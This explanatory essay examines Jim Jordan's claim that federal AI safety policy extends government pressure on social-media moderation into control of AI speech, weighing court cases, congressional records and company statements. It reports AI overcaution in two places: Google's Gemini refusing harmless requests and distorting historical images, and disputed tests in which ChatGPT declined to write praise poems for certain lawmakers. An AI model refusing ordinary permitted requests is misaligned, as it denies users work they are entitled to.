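# Jim Jordan's argument that AI safety and content moderation are speech policing

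## The social-media dispute behind the argument, 2022 to 2024

Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio, became chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee in January 2023. The committee drafts legislation on the courts, civil liberties and antitrust, and oversees the Justice Department and the FBI. Its chairman can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the committee can recommend that the House hold anyone who refuses to comply in contempt. It cannot fine a company or order it to change a product. Jordan argues that federal work on AI "safety", "trustworthiness" and bias repeats an earlier abuse. He says officials who had pressured social-media companies to restrict what people post then moved on to AI companies and the output of their models. His committee's staff made that case at length in a December 2024 report. His argument depends on a particular interpretation of the social-media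 dispute, which politicians, companies and judges have fought over since 2022.

Content moderation is a company's decision to remove, demote, label or allow what its users post. The term also covers limits on what an AI model will say. "Trust and safety" refers to the company departments, and the wider profession, that write and enforce rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. Platforms moderated content for years without prompting. Facebook began fact-checking and demoting misleading election claims in 2016 and has removed some false health claims since 2018, according to the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). By January 2020, a year before Joe Biden took office, it was deleting posts about supposed COVID-19 cures.

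Jawboning is government pressure on a private company to restrict speech, without a law or order that requires it. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a platform that deletes a post on its own judgment violates nobody's constitutional rights. It is harder to judge whether rights were violated when an official asked for the deletion.

### Persuasion and coercion

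The leading precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with a mandate to protect minors sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, told them that the police had the lists too, and reminded them of its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers followed up to see whether the distributors had complied. Although the commission could not punish anyone, the Supreme Court called the notices a "system of informal censorship". The Court still left officials room to consult private firms when the officials genuinely mean to help them obey the law. Lower courts have found that distinction hard to apply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024).

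The Supreme Court restated the rule in May 2024 in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that her department would go easy on unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had stated a valid claim, taking its allegations as true at that early stage. A plaintiff must describe conduct that a listener could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can also be coercive, but officials who only criticise a speaker, however fiercely, act lawfully.

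To tell the two apart, several appeals courts consider the official's word choice and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The justices treated these factors as guideposts rather than a fixed test, so each case depends heavily on its facts.

### The Twitter Files

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and gave selected internal emails and chat logs to writers including Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss and Michael Shellenberger. They published their findings on Twitter between December 2022 and March 2023 as the "Twitter Files". The documents showed that Twitter had been in regular contact with the government. Its head of trust and safety met the FBI and other agencies before the 2020 election, and the FBI reported accounts it suspected of spreading false election information. Many of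 these accounts had few followers and seemed to be joking. Both Biden's campaign and the Trump White House had asked Twitter to review or remove posts.

The most controversial allegation concerned Twitter's temporary suppression of an October 2020 *New York Post* story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. Musk said the company had acted under government orders, but Taibbi, who published the documents on the episode, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement. The FBI had warned platforms that Russia might hack and leak material before the election, and some companies then banned posts of hacked material. The warning had real consequences, but it was general, which is quite different from ordering a company to suppress a story.

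Twitter's own lawyers went further than Taibbi. Donald Trump had sued the company for banning his account after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and a judge had dismissed the suit. In 2023 Trump's lawyers tried to revive it with the Twitter Files, which they said pointed to an "unlawful government-Twitter partnership", according to MediaPost's *Twitter Was 'Censorship Proxy' For Government, Trump Tells Court* (2023). Twitter's lawyers, by then working for Musk, replied that the communications contained no specific government demand to remove content, let alone one backed by a threat, CNN (2023) reported. They wrote that the FBI's flags merely suggested that posts might break Twitter's rules, and that payments Musk had described as money for censorship were reimbursements for handling legal requests for user data. Their filing deserves some skepticism because Twitter, as the defendant,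 had a strong motive to deny coercion, which Taibbi did not have when he wrote about the laptop.

On 9 March 2023 Taibbi and Shellenberger testified at a hearing that Jordan convened. Shellenberger's 68-page statement alleged that a network of agencies and contractors kept "blacklists of disfavored people" and pressed platforms to act on them. He and others called this network the "censorship-industrial complex". Type Investigations' *How ideas of a vast censorship network moved from the online fringe* (2026), a nine-month inquiry with MIT Technology Review, traces how the phrase spread. The reporters found nearly 30,000 Twitter posts using it or the related "censorship industry" between September 2011 and March 2026, with a clear peak in the month of Jordan's hearing. Of the 13,475 accounts involved, 71% posted on the subject only once. Mike Benz, a former Trump State Department official,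 was the most prolific poster, and conservative outlets repeated reports from his Foundation for Freedom Online. Jordan's Judiciary subcommittee on the "Weaponization of the Federal Government" then investigated people and organisations that Benz and his allies had singled out.

Type Investigations calls the idea a conspiracy theory but acknowledges that platforms sometimes went too far and that parts of the government sometimes encouraged them. John Solomon, a conservative journalist who says he used the phrase as early as 2021, rejected the label and told the reporters that federally encouraged censorship "happened". Taibbi said he had seen the same techniques applied to the left and the right around the world. The post counts are incomplete because Twitter's search caps the number of results. A history of who repeated a claim also cannot establish whether the claim is true, and the emails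 that Jordan and the courts obtained are better evidence on that question.

### Jordan's subpoenas

Jordan had asked technology companies for documents in December 2022, when Republicans were still in the minority and he could not compel the companies to respond. On 15 February 2023 he subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, giving them until 23 March, CNN (2023) reported. The subpoenas covered communications with the executive branch about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation of content", according to CBS News' *House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenas big tech CEOs*. Jordan did not subpoena Twitter, whose release of the files he praised as a benchmark for transparency. His stated purpose was to consider new legal limits on how the executive branch works with technology companies.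 He said the committee first had to learn "how and to what extent the Executive Branch coerced and colluded" with them, wording that presupposed it had done so.

Press-freedom lawyers saw a danger in the inquiry itself, because a committee chairman who demands a company's moderation records is also an official putting pressure on decisions about speech. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press raised this objection in *New 'Church Committee' could censor in its crusade against censorship*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rule against coercion also binds members of Congress, although the Constitution gives them immunity for legislative acts. Jordan has kept demanding company records. By March 2026 he had subpoenaed documents from ten companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and xAI, and was investigating their contacts with European regulators, according to the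 House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

On 12 April 2023 Jordan subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group that studied abuse of online platforms. The observatory belonged to two coalitions, the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project, which tracked false claims about the 2020 election and COVID-19 vaccines. Their members logged posts and whole "narratives" as tickets in a shared database and passed them to platforms. Stanford withheld the tickets, and its lawyer told the House Judiciary Committee that they concerned only a student research project. In a letter of 1 June, which the committee published in *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023), Jordan threatened to enforce the subpoena and wrote that the government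 and the platforms had themselves sent and received information through the tickets.

Jordan's best figure came from the Election Integrity Partnership, which had reported that Twitter, Google, Facebook and TikTok each responded to at least 75% of the tickets they were tagged in. That makes it harder to describe the partnership's work as a mere classroom exercise. But a response doesn't necessarily mean the platform removed the post, and a private researcher who reports a post to a platform is exercising free speech unless the government directs the work.

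Committee staff reviewed tens of thousands of emails and other nonpublic documents for an interim report on the White House, dated 1 May 2024. They concluded that by the end of 2021 Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in direct response to White House criticism, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024). Staff wrote that the targets included true information, satire and books. They also argued that the White House had leverage because the companies wanted other things from the administration.

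One Facebook document is especially useful to Jordan. When asked why the company had removed posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory, an executive explained that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". The Twitter Files had lacked such an account from a participant of what caused a decision, but the words "and others" leave unclear how much of the pressure came from the government.

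### *Murthy v. Missouri*

Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022, in a case first known as *Missouri v. Biden*. Five individuals joined them that August: three doctors who questioned pandemic policies, the owner of the news website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a healthcare activist. On 4 July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana ruled that officials had probably coerced platforms, or encouraged them so heavily that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's own. He issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, that barred officials at the White House and several agencies from urging platforms to suppress protected speech.

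The Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed in part, finding that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, while the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had only "significantly encouraged" them. The judges dropped the State Department and an infectious-disease institute from the injunction and narrowed it to prohibit only coercion and significant encouragement. The Supreme Court suspended the narrowed injunction and took the case.

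On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3, holding that no plaintiff had shown standing to seek the injunction. To have standing, a person who sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts in response to something a defendant did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, asked for evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed a plaintiff's speech on that topic. Hines came closest to showing this, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its exchanges with the White House and the CDC, and those exchanges had largely died down by the time she sued.

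The majority did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment or whether the Fifth Circuit had applied the right test. Barrett accepted that officials "played a role in at least some of the platforms' moderation choices", but wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared "clearly erroneous". For example, his proof of a "streamlined process for censorship requests" was a portal that Twitter mentioned after a White House official asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

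Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for Hines. He focused on how officials from the White House and the Surgeon General's office dealt with Facebook, and drew partly on call notes that Jordan's committee had released after Doughty's injunction. In March 2021 Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, accused Facebook of "hiding the ball" on vaccine misinformation, and his colleague Andy Slavitt wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Facebook said it would demote a Tucker Carlson video about a vaccine but not remove it, because it broke no rule that required removal. Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". In May the White House press secretary called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and, in the same answer, mentioned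 Biden's support for antitrust enforcement. Alito stressed how much Facebook had to lose from antitrust suits and any change to Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and he called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

Under the factors in *Vullo*, the tone of these exchanges is strong evidence of coercion, and Flaherty's authority is weaker evidence. Unlike Vullo, who could open an investigation, Flaherty could not open an antitrust case, but he worked for a president whose appointees could. It is harder to establish that White House pressure changed what Facebook removed. In an internal email that the committee published and Alito quoted, Facebook staff attributed the company's February 2021 decision to remove laboratory-leak posts to "tense conversations" with the new administration. That is difficult to reconcile with Barrett's statement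 that Facebook announced its expanded COVID-19 rules early that month, before White House officials had begun communicating with it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jordan on 26 August 2024 that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta for months in 2021 to take down COVID-19 content, including humour and satire, and had shown frustration when it disagreed. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not having objected more publicly, but he also wrote that the decisions to remove content had been Meta's own. The letter is strong evidence of jawboning, but Zuckerberg did not say that Meta had no choice, and he had an interest in good relations with Republicans ten weeks before an election. Google sent Jordan a comparable letter in September 2025.

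The lawsuit continued after the Supreme Court's ruling. In November 2024 Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. But Trump returned to office in January 2025 and signed an order accusing his predecessor of censorship, so the defendants now answered to a president who agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the doctors who had sued left the case to take government posts, including Jay Bhattacharya, who became director of the National Institutes of Health.

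The parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, ending the case, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA for ten years from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from dictating their moderation decisions. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false, as long as they make no threat.

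In *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, announced that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The text does not support him, because the parties agreed that it should not be read as an admission on any issue of law or fact except where it explicitly says otherwise. Renée DiResta argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do* (2026) that the government's side by then wanted to lose. She used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory and is hardly neutral, but the wording of the decree supports her on this point. The only rulings in this case on whether Biden officials violated the First Amendment are preliminary ones by Doughty and the Fifth Circuit, and the Supreme Court reversed the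 injunction they supported without deciding that question.

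## Jordan's case that AI safety policy controls speech

Jordan's case about AI starts from the claim that officials coerced social-media companies, which he treats as proved although the courts left the question open. He argues that officials pressed platforms to suppress lawful posts, and that the same administration then asked AI companies to reduce "harmful bias" and "misinformation" in their models. Neither term has a settled legal meaning, so a company has to guess what would satisfy officials. A company that also needs merger approvals, export licences and federal contracts will guess cautiously, and its model will refuse or soften more answers than anyone asked for. On this view, a request can work as an order even if officials call it voluntary and threaten nobody.

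AI makes the argument stronger in at least one respect. People whose posts disappear from Facebook can often find out and complain, but chatbot users see only the answer and have little way of knowing what the developer trained the model to leave out. A single such decision also affects every user at once.

Jordan's case depends largely on what counts as coercion. He defined it on 6 February 2024, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). He said Facebook and YouTube "caved" because they had to keep good relations with the White House for important policy decisions. "We call that coercion." The Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Vullo*, under which courts look for a threat. Large companies always want something from the government, so under Jordan's definition almost any official request to them would be coercive. He could reply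 that the companies' fear is real whether or not a judge can find a threat in the emails. That is a good reason for Congress to write new limits, but a weaker reason to conclude that officials have already broken the law.

### Grants for moderation tools

Jordan's first substantial material about AI concerned grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. In February 2024, staff of the Weaponization Subcommittee published an interim report on NSF grants for research into online misinformation. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, quotes the report's main charge in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. It alleged that the grants paid for "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools" that governments and large technology companies could use to shape public opinion.

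Katelynn Richardson, a reporter at the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, described the programme at the February hearing. In September 2021 the NSF gave twelve teams $750,000 each under a research track called Track F. Six teams advanced to a second stage in 2022 and received another $5 million. If each got that sum, as a Republican member's figure of $5.75 million for one company suggests, the track cost about $39 million. A University of Wisconsin team was building a dashboard to help journalists find and correct misinformation, with "vaccine hesitancy" and "electoral skepticism" among its special interests. Another grantee, Meedan, was developing algorithms to scan millions of posts and match them to misinformation "narratives".

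Jordan's best evidence came from University of Michigan researchers working on a tool called WiseDex. According to notes from their first presentation to the NSF, they offered to help "policymakers at platforms" who wanted to hand difficult judgments to someone outside the company, "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The researchers used the word "censorship" for their own work in a pitch for public money, so it is hard to dismiss as a partisan label. But the customers in that pitch were platforms, which could decline the service, and the passage that Jordan read out gives no government official a say over which posts would be removed.

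Jordan's argument was weaker when he cited a proposal for tools "to assist" rural and indigenous communities, veterans, older adults and military families, whom the researchers thought unusually susceptible to misinformation. He told the hearing that the researchers wanted to censor these people, although the words he quoted describe helping them. He also attributed to the NSF a disparaging passage, actually written by applicants, about Americans who hold the Bible and the Constitution sacred and prefer primary sources to expert consensus. Taxpayers may still resent paying for research that starts from such a view of them, whether or not it counts as censorship.

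Richardson testified that, according to emails the committee had obtained, the NSF responded to her reporting with a media strategy that told grantees to stress the "pro-democracy" nature of their projects. Officials also privately considered removing videos about the projects from YouTube. Committee staff called this a "years-long, intentional effort" to hide the NSF's role, and Hageman quotes the passage. The emails Richardson described support a charge of evasiveness, but they provide much less evidence of how the tools would have affected anyone's speech.

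When the government restricts speech because of its content, it must normally show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, argued that an agency could avoid that test by paying someone else to build the tools for restricting speech. Earlier in the hearing, Norman Eisen, a Brookings Institution fellow who testified for the other side, had said after a quick reading of the staff report that much of its evidence appeared to concern legitimate sponsorship of science. He asked the committee to release more of the testimony it had taken in private. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, wanted to end the dispute by stopping NSF funding for Track F and for disinformation research, and put a one-page bill to do so into the record.

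### "Safety or alignment"

The grants concerned AI tools for moderating what people post. At the same hearing, Greg Lukianoff, a witness, said governments might restrict AI itself. Lukianoff runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group that defends speakers of any politics, and told the members he was left of centre. He warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a small number of Americans decide which ideas, and even which questions, everyone else may explore "in the name of 'safety or alignment'". Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers or users intend.

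Lukianoff's argument was partly about market power. He thought a government monopoly on advanced AI was less likely than regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The few surviving models would then share the same biases and produce "official facts" that nobody could check against a rival model. He wanted many competing models instead. He was more measured than the Republicans questioning him. Massie wrongly described Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an attempt to "ban AI". Lukianoff answered that parts of the order were good, but that it was based on the assumption that hate speech should be regulated. He had learned from his work on university campuses that vague rules of that kind end up covering ordinary opinions.

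He then gave what he called a comical example, saying his staff had asked ChatGPT for poems explaining why each member of the panel was the best politician in the country, and it had refused outright only for Republicans, including Jordan. Stacey Plaskett, the senior Democrat, responded by entering into the record a ChatGPT poem praising Jordan, along with others about his Republican colleagues. Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so neither result proves much. Even a consistent refusal would be evidence of how OpenAI had built ChatGPT, not that a federal official had asked for the refusal.

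Eisen took the contrary legal view that the First Amendment allows the government to tell AI companies its views about safety, to use AI, and to support research on it. The Supreme Court's rule on persuasion supports his first point, but it does not settle Jordan's factual question of whether officials went beyond persuasion.

Later that month, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after users who asked for historical scenes received pictures such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. In March 2024, Jordan asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, for documents on any federal role in the model's behavior. Gemini gave him his first example of a leading AI product visibly distorting its output in the direction he complained of, but he did not yet have evidence that the government had caused it.

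### "Censorship's Next Frontier"

In December 2024, subcommittee staff combined these arguments in a second report, "Censorship's Next Frontier". It describes two threats. The government may fund AI that censors people, as staff believed the NSF had done, or it may influence what an AI model will say, which the report also treats as censorship. The argument about AI safety policy mainly concerns the second threat.

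Staff built the case as a timeline, starting with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and cannot fine anyone. In January 2023 NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which listed fairness, with harmful bias kept under control, as a feature of trustworthy AI. That July the first companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House. Biden's executive order in October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. It also required NIST to write further guidance on generative AI, which produces text and images. The AI Safety Institute opened within NIST in November.

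In July 2024, NIST published new guidance that listed twelve risks, including harmful bias, "information integrity" (which covers misinformation), and help with chemical and biological weapons. In August, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

Each of these steps looks modest alone. Together, they let staff argue that terms from a voluntary document had spread to pledges to the White House, and then to the work of a federal body that could examine models before their public release. A company in that position had reason to care what the government meant by "harmful bias", even though NIST could not punish it. The reporting requirement supports the argument most because it was compulsory. The timeline can show that officials had an opportunity to influence a model, but showing that they did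 would require finding an answer that changed because of their pressure.

The report's constitutional claim is that the First Amendment protects speech that people create and receive with the help of AI. By this reasoning, officials who may not forbid an opinion also may not suppress it by pressuring the company whose software helps people express it. A court could accept this claim without giving AI models rights of their own, because developers and users already have First Amendment rights. But the claim requires government action, so it depends on proof that officials pressured companies.

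Staff recommended that the federal government stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when they concern misinformation or bias. They also wanted it to stop funding censorship-related research and stop working with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship. Finally, they urged Congress to avoid needless AI regulation, arguing that it gives officials leverage over companies.

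That last recommendation extends the argument well beyond speech. If leverage is the danger, even a licensing rule meant only to prevent biological attacks is dangerous, because the agency that grants the licence could use its power to ask for something else. The recommendation on algorithms is also very broad. Read literally, it would stop a civil-rights agency from telling an employer that its hiring software unlawfully rejects women.

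### The letters to sixteen companies

On 13 March 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies about their dealings with the Biden administration. The recipients were Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These were the same sixteen companies that had made the voluntary commitments to Biden's White House. Elon Musk's xAI had not signed the commitments and did not receive a letter.

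Jordan asked for every document and every exchange with the Biden administration "related to content moderation and suppression", according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. That covers a great deal at an AI company, because developers train models to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes, malicious software and sexual images of children, and each refusal suppresses content. The request would arguably cover an email to the AI Safety Institute about whether a new model could be tricked into explaining how to culture a pathogen, as well as any email about the model's treatment of Republicans.

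Jordan can reasonably defend this breadth. He suspects that officials pursued political aims in the name of safety, and a request limited to documents about political censorship would miss any that described those aims as safety work. But such a broad request may also make companies warier of writing candidly to government testers about real dangers, because a congressional committee may later ask for the correspondence.

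Some journalists called the letters subpoenas, including Nguyen in the headline and text of *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke*. The House Judiciary Committee's public index of correspondence, *Letters*, lists each one as a letter "for information". It lists the demands Jordan had sent to eight technology companies two weeks earlier as subpoenas. The distinction matters because a company may decline a letter without legal penalty.

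Little is publicly known to have come of the letters, and no document has emerged from them in which a Biden official tells an AI company to change what its model says. The index, which runs to 22 July 2026, lists no later subpoena to the sixteen companies on the Biden-era question, but it is incomplete, since it omits a subpoena that Jordan sent to OpenAI in November 2025 on another subject. The companies may have answered privately or had no such document to hand over. Either way, the committee has produced nothing on AI comparable to the internal Facebook emails that made its social-media case worth taking seriously.

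### The turn to foreign rules

The eight subpoenas of February 2025 were part of a separate inquiry, which has since led to more. Jordan demanded that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X hand over their communications with foreign governments about complying with speech restrictions, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). The committee cited court orders in Brazil and Australia requiring X to take content down worldwide. It was concerned that companies facing such demands would also restrict what Americans can read. In September it held a hearing called "Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation", according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*.

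Jordan brought an AI developer into this inquiry on 5 November 2025, when he subpoenaed OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that his letter to Sam Altman, the chief executive, named the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil as places whose rules on disinformation and harmful content could limit what American users can say on AI platforms. According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), the subpoena rested on the premise that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content. The law places its heaviest duties on services of that size, which must assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to public debate.

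Jordan's argument about Brussels is the same as the earlier one about the White House, and in one way it is easier to make. The Digital Services Act is binding and carries fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so Jordan does not have to show that a voluntary request was really an order. He must show that a company changed its product for Americans because of a European rule. He also cannot make his constitutional claim, because the First Amendment does not bind the European Commission.

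In his March 2026 letters, Jordan reminded the ten companies then under subpoena that they had to hand over their communications with European officials. The House Judiciary Committee said the companies had already produced thousands of internal documents and exchanges with the European Commission. It also said the subpoenas let companies disclose documents without interference from foreign governments, which suggests that some of them may have welcomed being legally required to cooperate. In his letter to TikTok (House Judiciary Committee, 2026), Jordan accused the Commission of a "decade-long censorship campaign" and of trying to hide its efforts from the public.

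The House Judiciary Committee's index lists two other times Jordan contacted foreign governments. In May 2026, he and Brian Mast, another Republican chairman, wrote to Canada's public safety minister about a cybersecurity bill. In July, Jordan asked a British official for a briefing on a proposal that would make American social-media companies display government-approved news sources. The index doesn't describe either contact as being about AI.

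### After the November 2026 elections

Jordan will lose the committee's subpoena power in January 2027. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), and the majority party chairs every committee. Parry and Castro reported in *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses* (2026) that House Republicans chose Jordan as their next minority leader on 10 November by 106 votes to 73. The post gives him more power within his party, but not the power to issue subpoenas. His existing subpoenas lapse when the current Congress ends unless the new chairman renews them.

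Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, is due to take over the committee and has other plans for it. He has said that law firms that struck deals with Trump in early 2025 should expect subpoenas because they "capitulated to these coercive tactics", according to Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026). Like Jordan, Raskin alleges that private organisations gave in to a president they feared displeasing.

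Boggioni writes in *Jim Jordan's promotion sets off GOP war as Trump troubles loom* that Scott Fitzgerald, Laurel Lee and Lance Gooden are competing to succeed Jordan as the committee's senior Republican, and that the party is due to choose in the second week of December. Fitzgerald has promised to force Democrats to vote on subpoenas. Republicans could use such a vote to revive the AI inquiry, but would need Democratic support to win.

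## Where Jordan and his critics disagree, and what the evidence shows

Jordan and his critics agree that the Biden administration wanted to influence how companies built AI. His critics deny that officials used threats to do it, or that most of the officials' requests concerned opinions. Some also accuse Jordan of putting the same kind of pressure on companies.

### Were the voluntary commitments coerced?

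Seven companies, including Google and Microsoft, made the first commitments on 21 July 2023, and eight more joined that September. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. Companies would "red-team" their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments. They would protect the unreleased files that make up a trained model, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to publish each major model's abilities and limits, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI to help address problems such as cancer.

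Jordan can point to an NPR interview, carried by Michigan Public (2023), in which Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to "enforce" the commitments, even though they were voluntary. The White House described them as a first step towards "binding obligations", and in September its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". A company could reasonably conclude that the officials making requests would later write its rules. Zients also cited the government's slowness over social media as a reason to move fast on AI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). This fits Jordan's claim that officials carried their social media campaign over into AI.

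But Zients then told NPR that "we do need legislation", and he made the same point in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). By asking Congress for more authority, he was admitting that he didn't have enough. Michigan Public noted that the White House had no exact plan for making companies keep their promises. Consumer law does let the government pursue a company that breaks a public promise, but that law doesn't concern a model's opinions.

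The interview appeared on the day the first seven companies announced their commitments, so it can't have pushed them into signing, though it could have influenced the companies that joined later. Officials may have said similar things in private beforehand, but the warning reported in Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* was some way short of a threat. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met many of the executives in May and told them that industry was responsible for making its products safe.

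The companies also gave up little. Google's governance lead testified that external testing was the only commitment the company was not already meeting. Bloomberg Government reported that the package formalised and expanded measures already under way at major AI firms. Companies did not need an outside group's approval to release a model, and they had to report risks such as bias but did not have to eliminate them. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed every commitment and added several of its own.

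A company acting under threat doesn't usually volunteer for more obligations. Jordan could answer that Microsoft had its own reasons to welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, the regulatory capture Lukianoff warned about. Users might be no better off, but Microsoft would be cooperating willingly.

Zients's tone and his position beside the president help Jordan under the factors that appeals courts use. But Zients named no punishment, and neither Google's testimony nor Microsoft's statement describes a threat. A court would probably not find coercion on this evidence. Jordan would also have to identify speech that the commitments suppressed, and the only change Google's witness described was in who tests its models.

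### Gemini's false images and the politics of chatbots

The Gemini episode is a better example of distorted output. Besides the German soldiers, Gemini produced pictures of Native Americans in Viking dress, according to GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race*. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong*, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed two errors. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people in response to requests such as football players, because it has users all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

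Raghavan did not mention the government. This is only modest evidence against Jordan's theory, because Google had little to gain in February 2024 from blaming an administration that regulated it. Jordan can also point out that Google had promised the White House seven months earlier to study how to avoid "harmful bias", and that needless refusals are what his theory predicts from a nervous company. But the commitments did not include producing diverse pictures, and Google had an obvious commercial reason to want them.

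NIST later addressed the problem that Google had been trying to fix. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), published that July, notes that image generators show too few women and minorities when users ask for chief executives, doctors or judges, and recommends techniques to reduce such biases. This guidance cannot have caused the Gemini images, because NIST published it five months after Google withdrew them. But NIST's general framework of January 2023, which listed fairness among its aims, came before the images, so some federal influence remains possible. Nine months after Jordan asked Alphabet for documents, the December 2024 staff report said only that federal pressure "may have" caused the images.

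By September 2025 Google was willing to criticise the Biden administration in writing. Yet the pressure Jordan highlighted from Google's letter concerned COVID-19 and election content on YouTube. He would have had strong reason to publicise a similar complaint about Gemini if he had found one.

The wider claim that chatbots lean left needs evidence from more than one faulty product. Lukianoff's ChatGPT test gave the subcommittee a simple comparison. According to the House Judiciary Committee's record of the February 2024 hearing, he named two members, Jordan and Dan Bishop, for whom ChatGPT refused to write a poem of praise. It wrote only generic poems for two others, Matt Gaetz and Harriet Hageman. All four were Republicans, but so were twelve of the subcommittee's 21 members. If the affected members had been chosen at random, there would be about a 31% chance that both refusals involved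 Republicans and about an 8% chance that all four poor results did.

That is suggestive at best. Lukianoff told the members that the pattern was consistent and that he had screenshots, but he did not say how many runs there had been. Repeated runs would make the evidence much stronger. Democratic staff got the opposite result from ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote poems for eleven of the twelve Republicans, including all four whom Lukianoff had named. A convincing test would use many matched requests about both parties, repeat each one, and have people of different politics grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its guidance, NIST similarly warns developers not to generalise from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

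Jordan's own witness, Lukianoff, told the subcommittee that people on "my side of the political fence" were building their bias into the technology. He did not blame officials for this bias, and if he is right, ending federal contact with AI companies would not remove it.

### Safety tests and opinions

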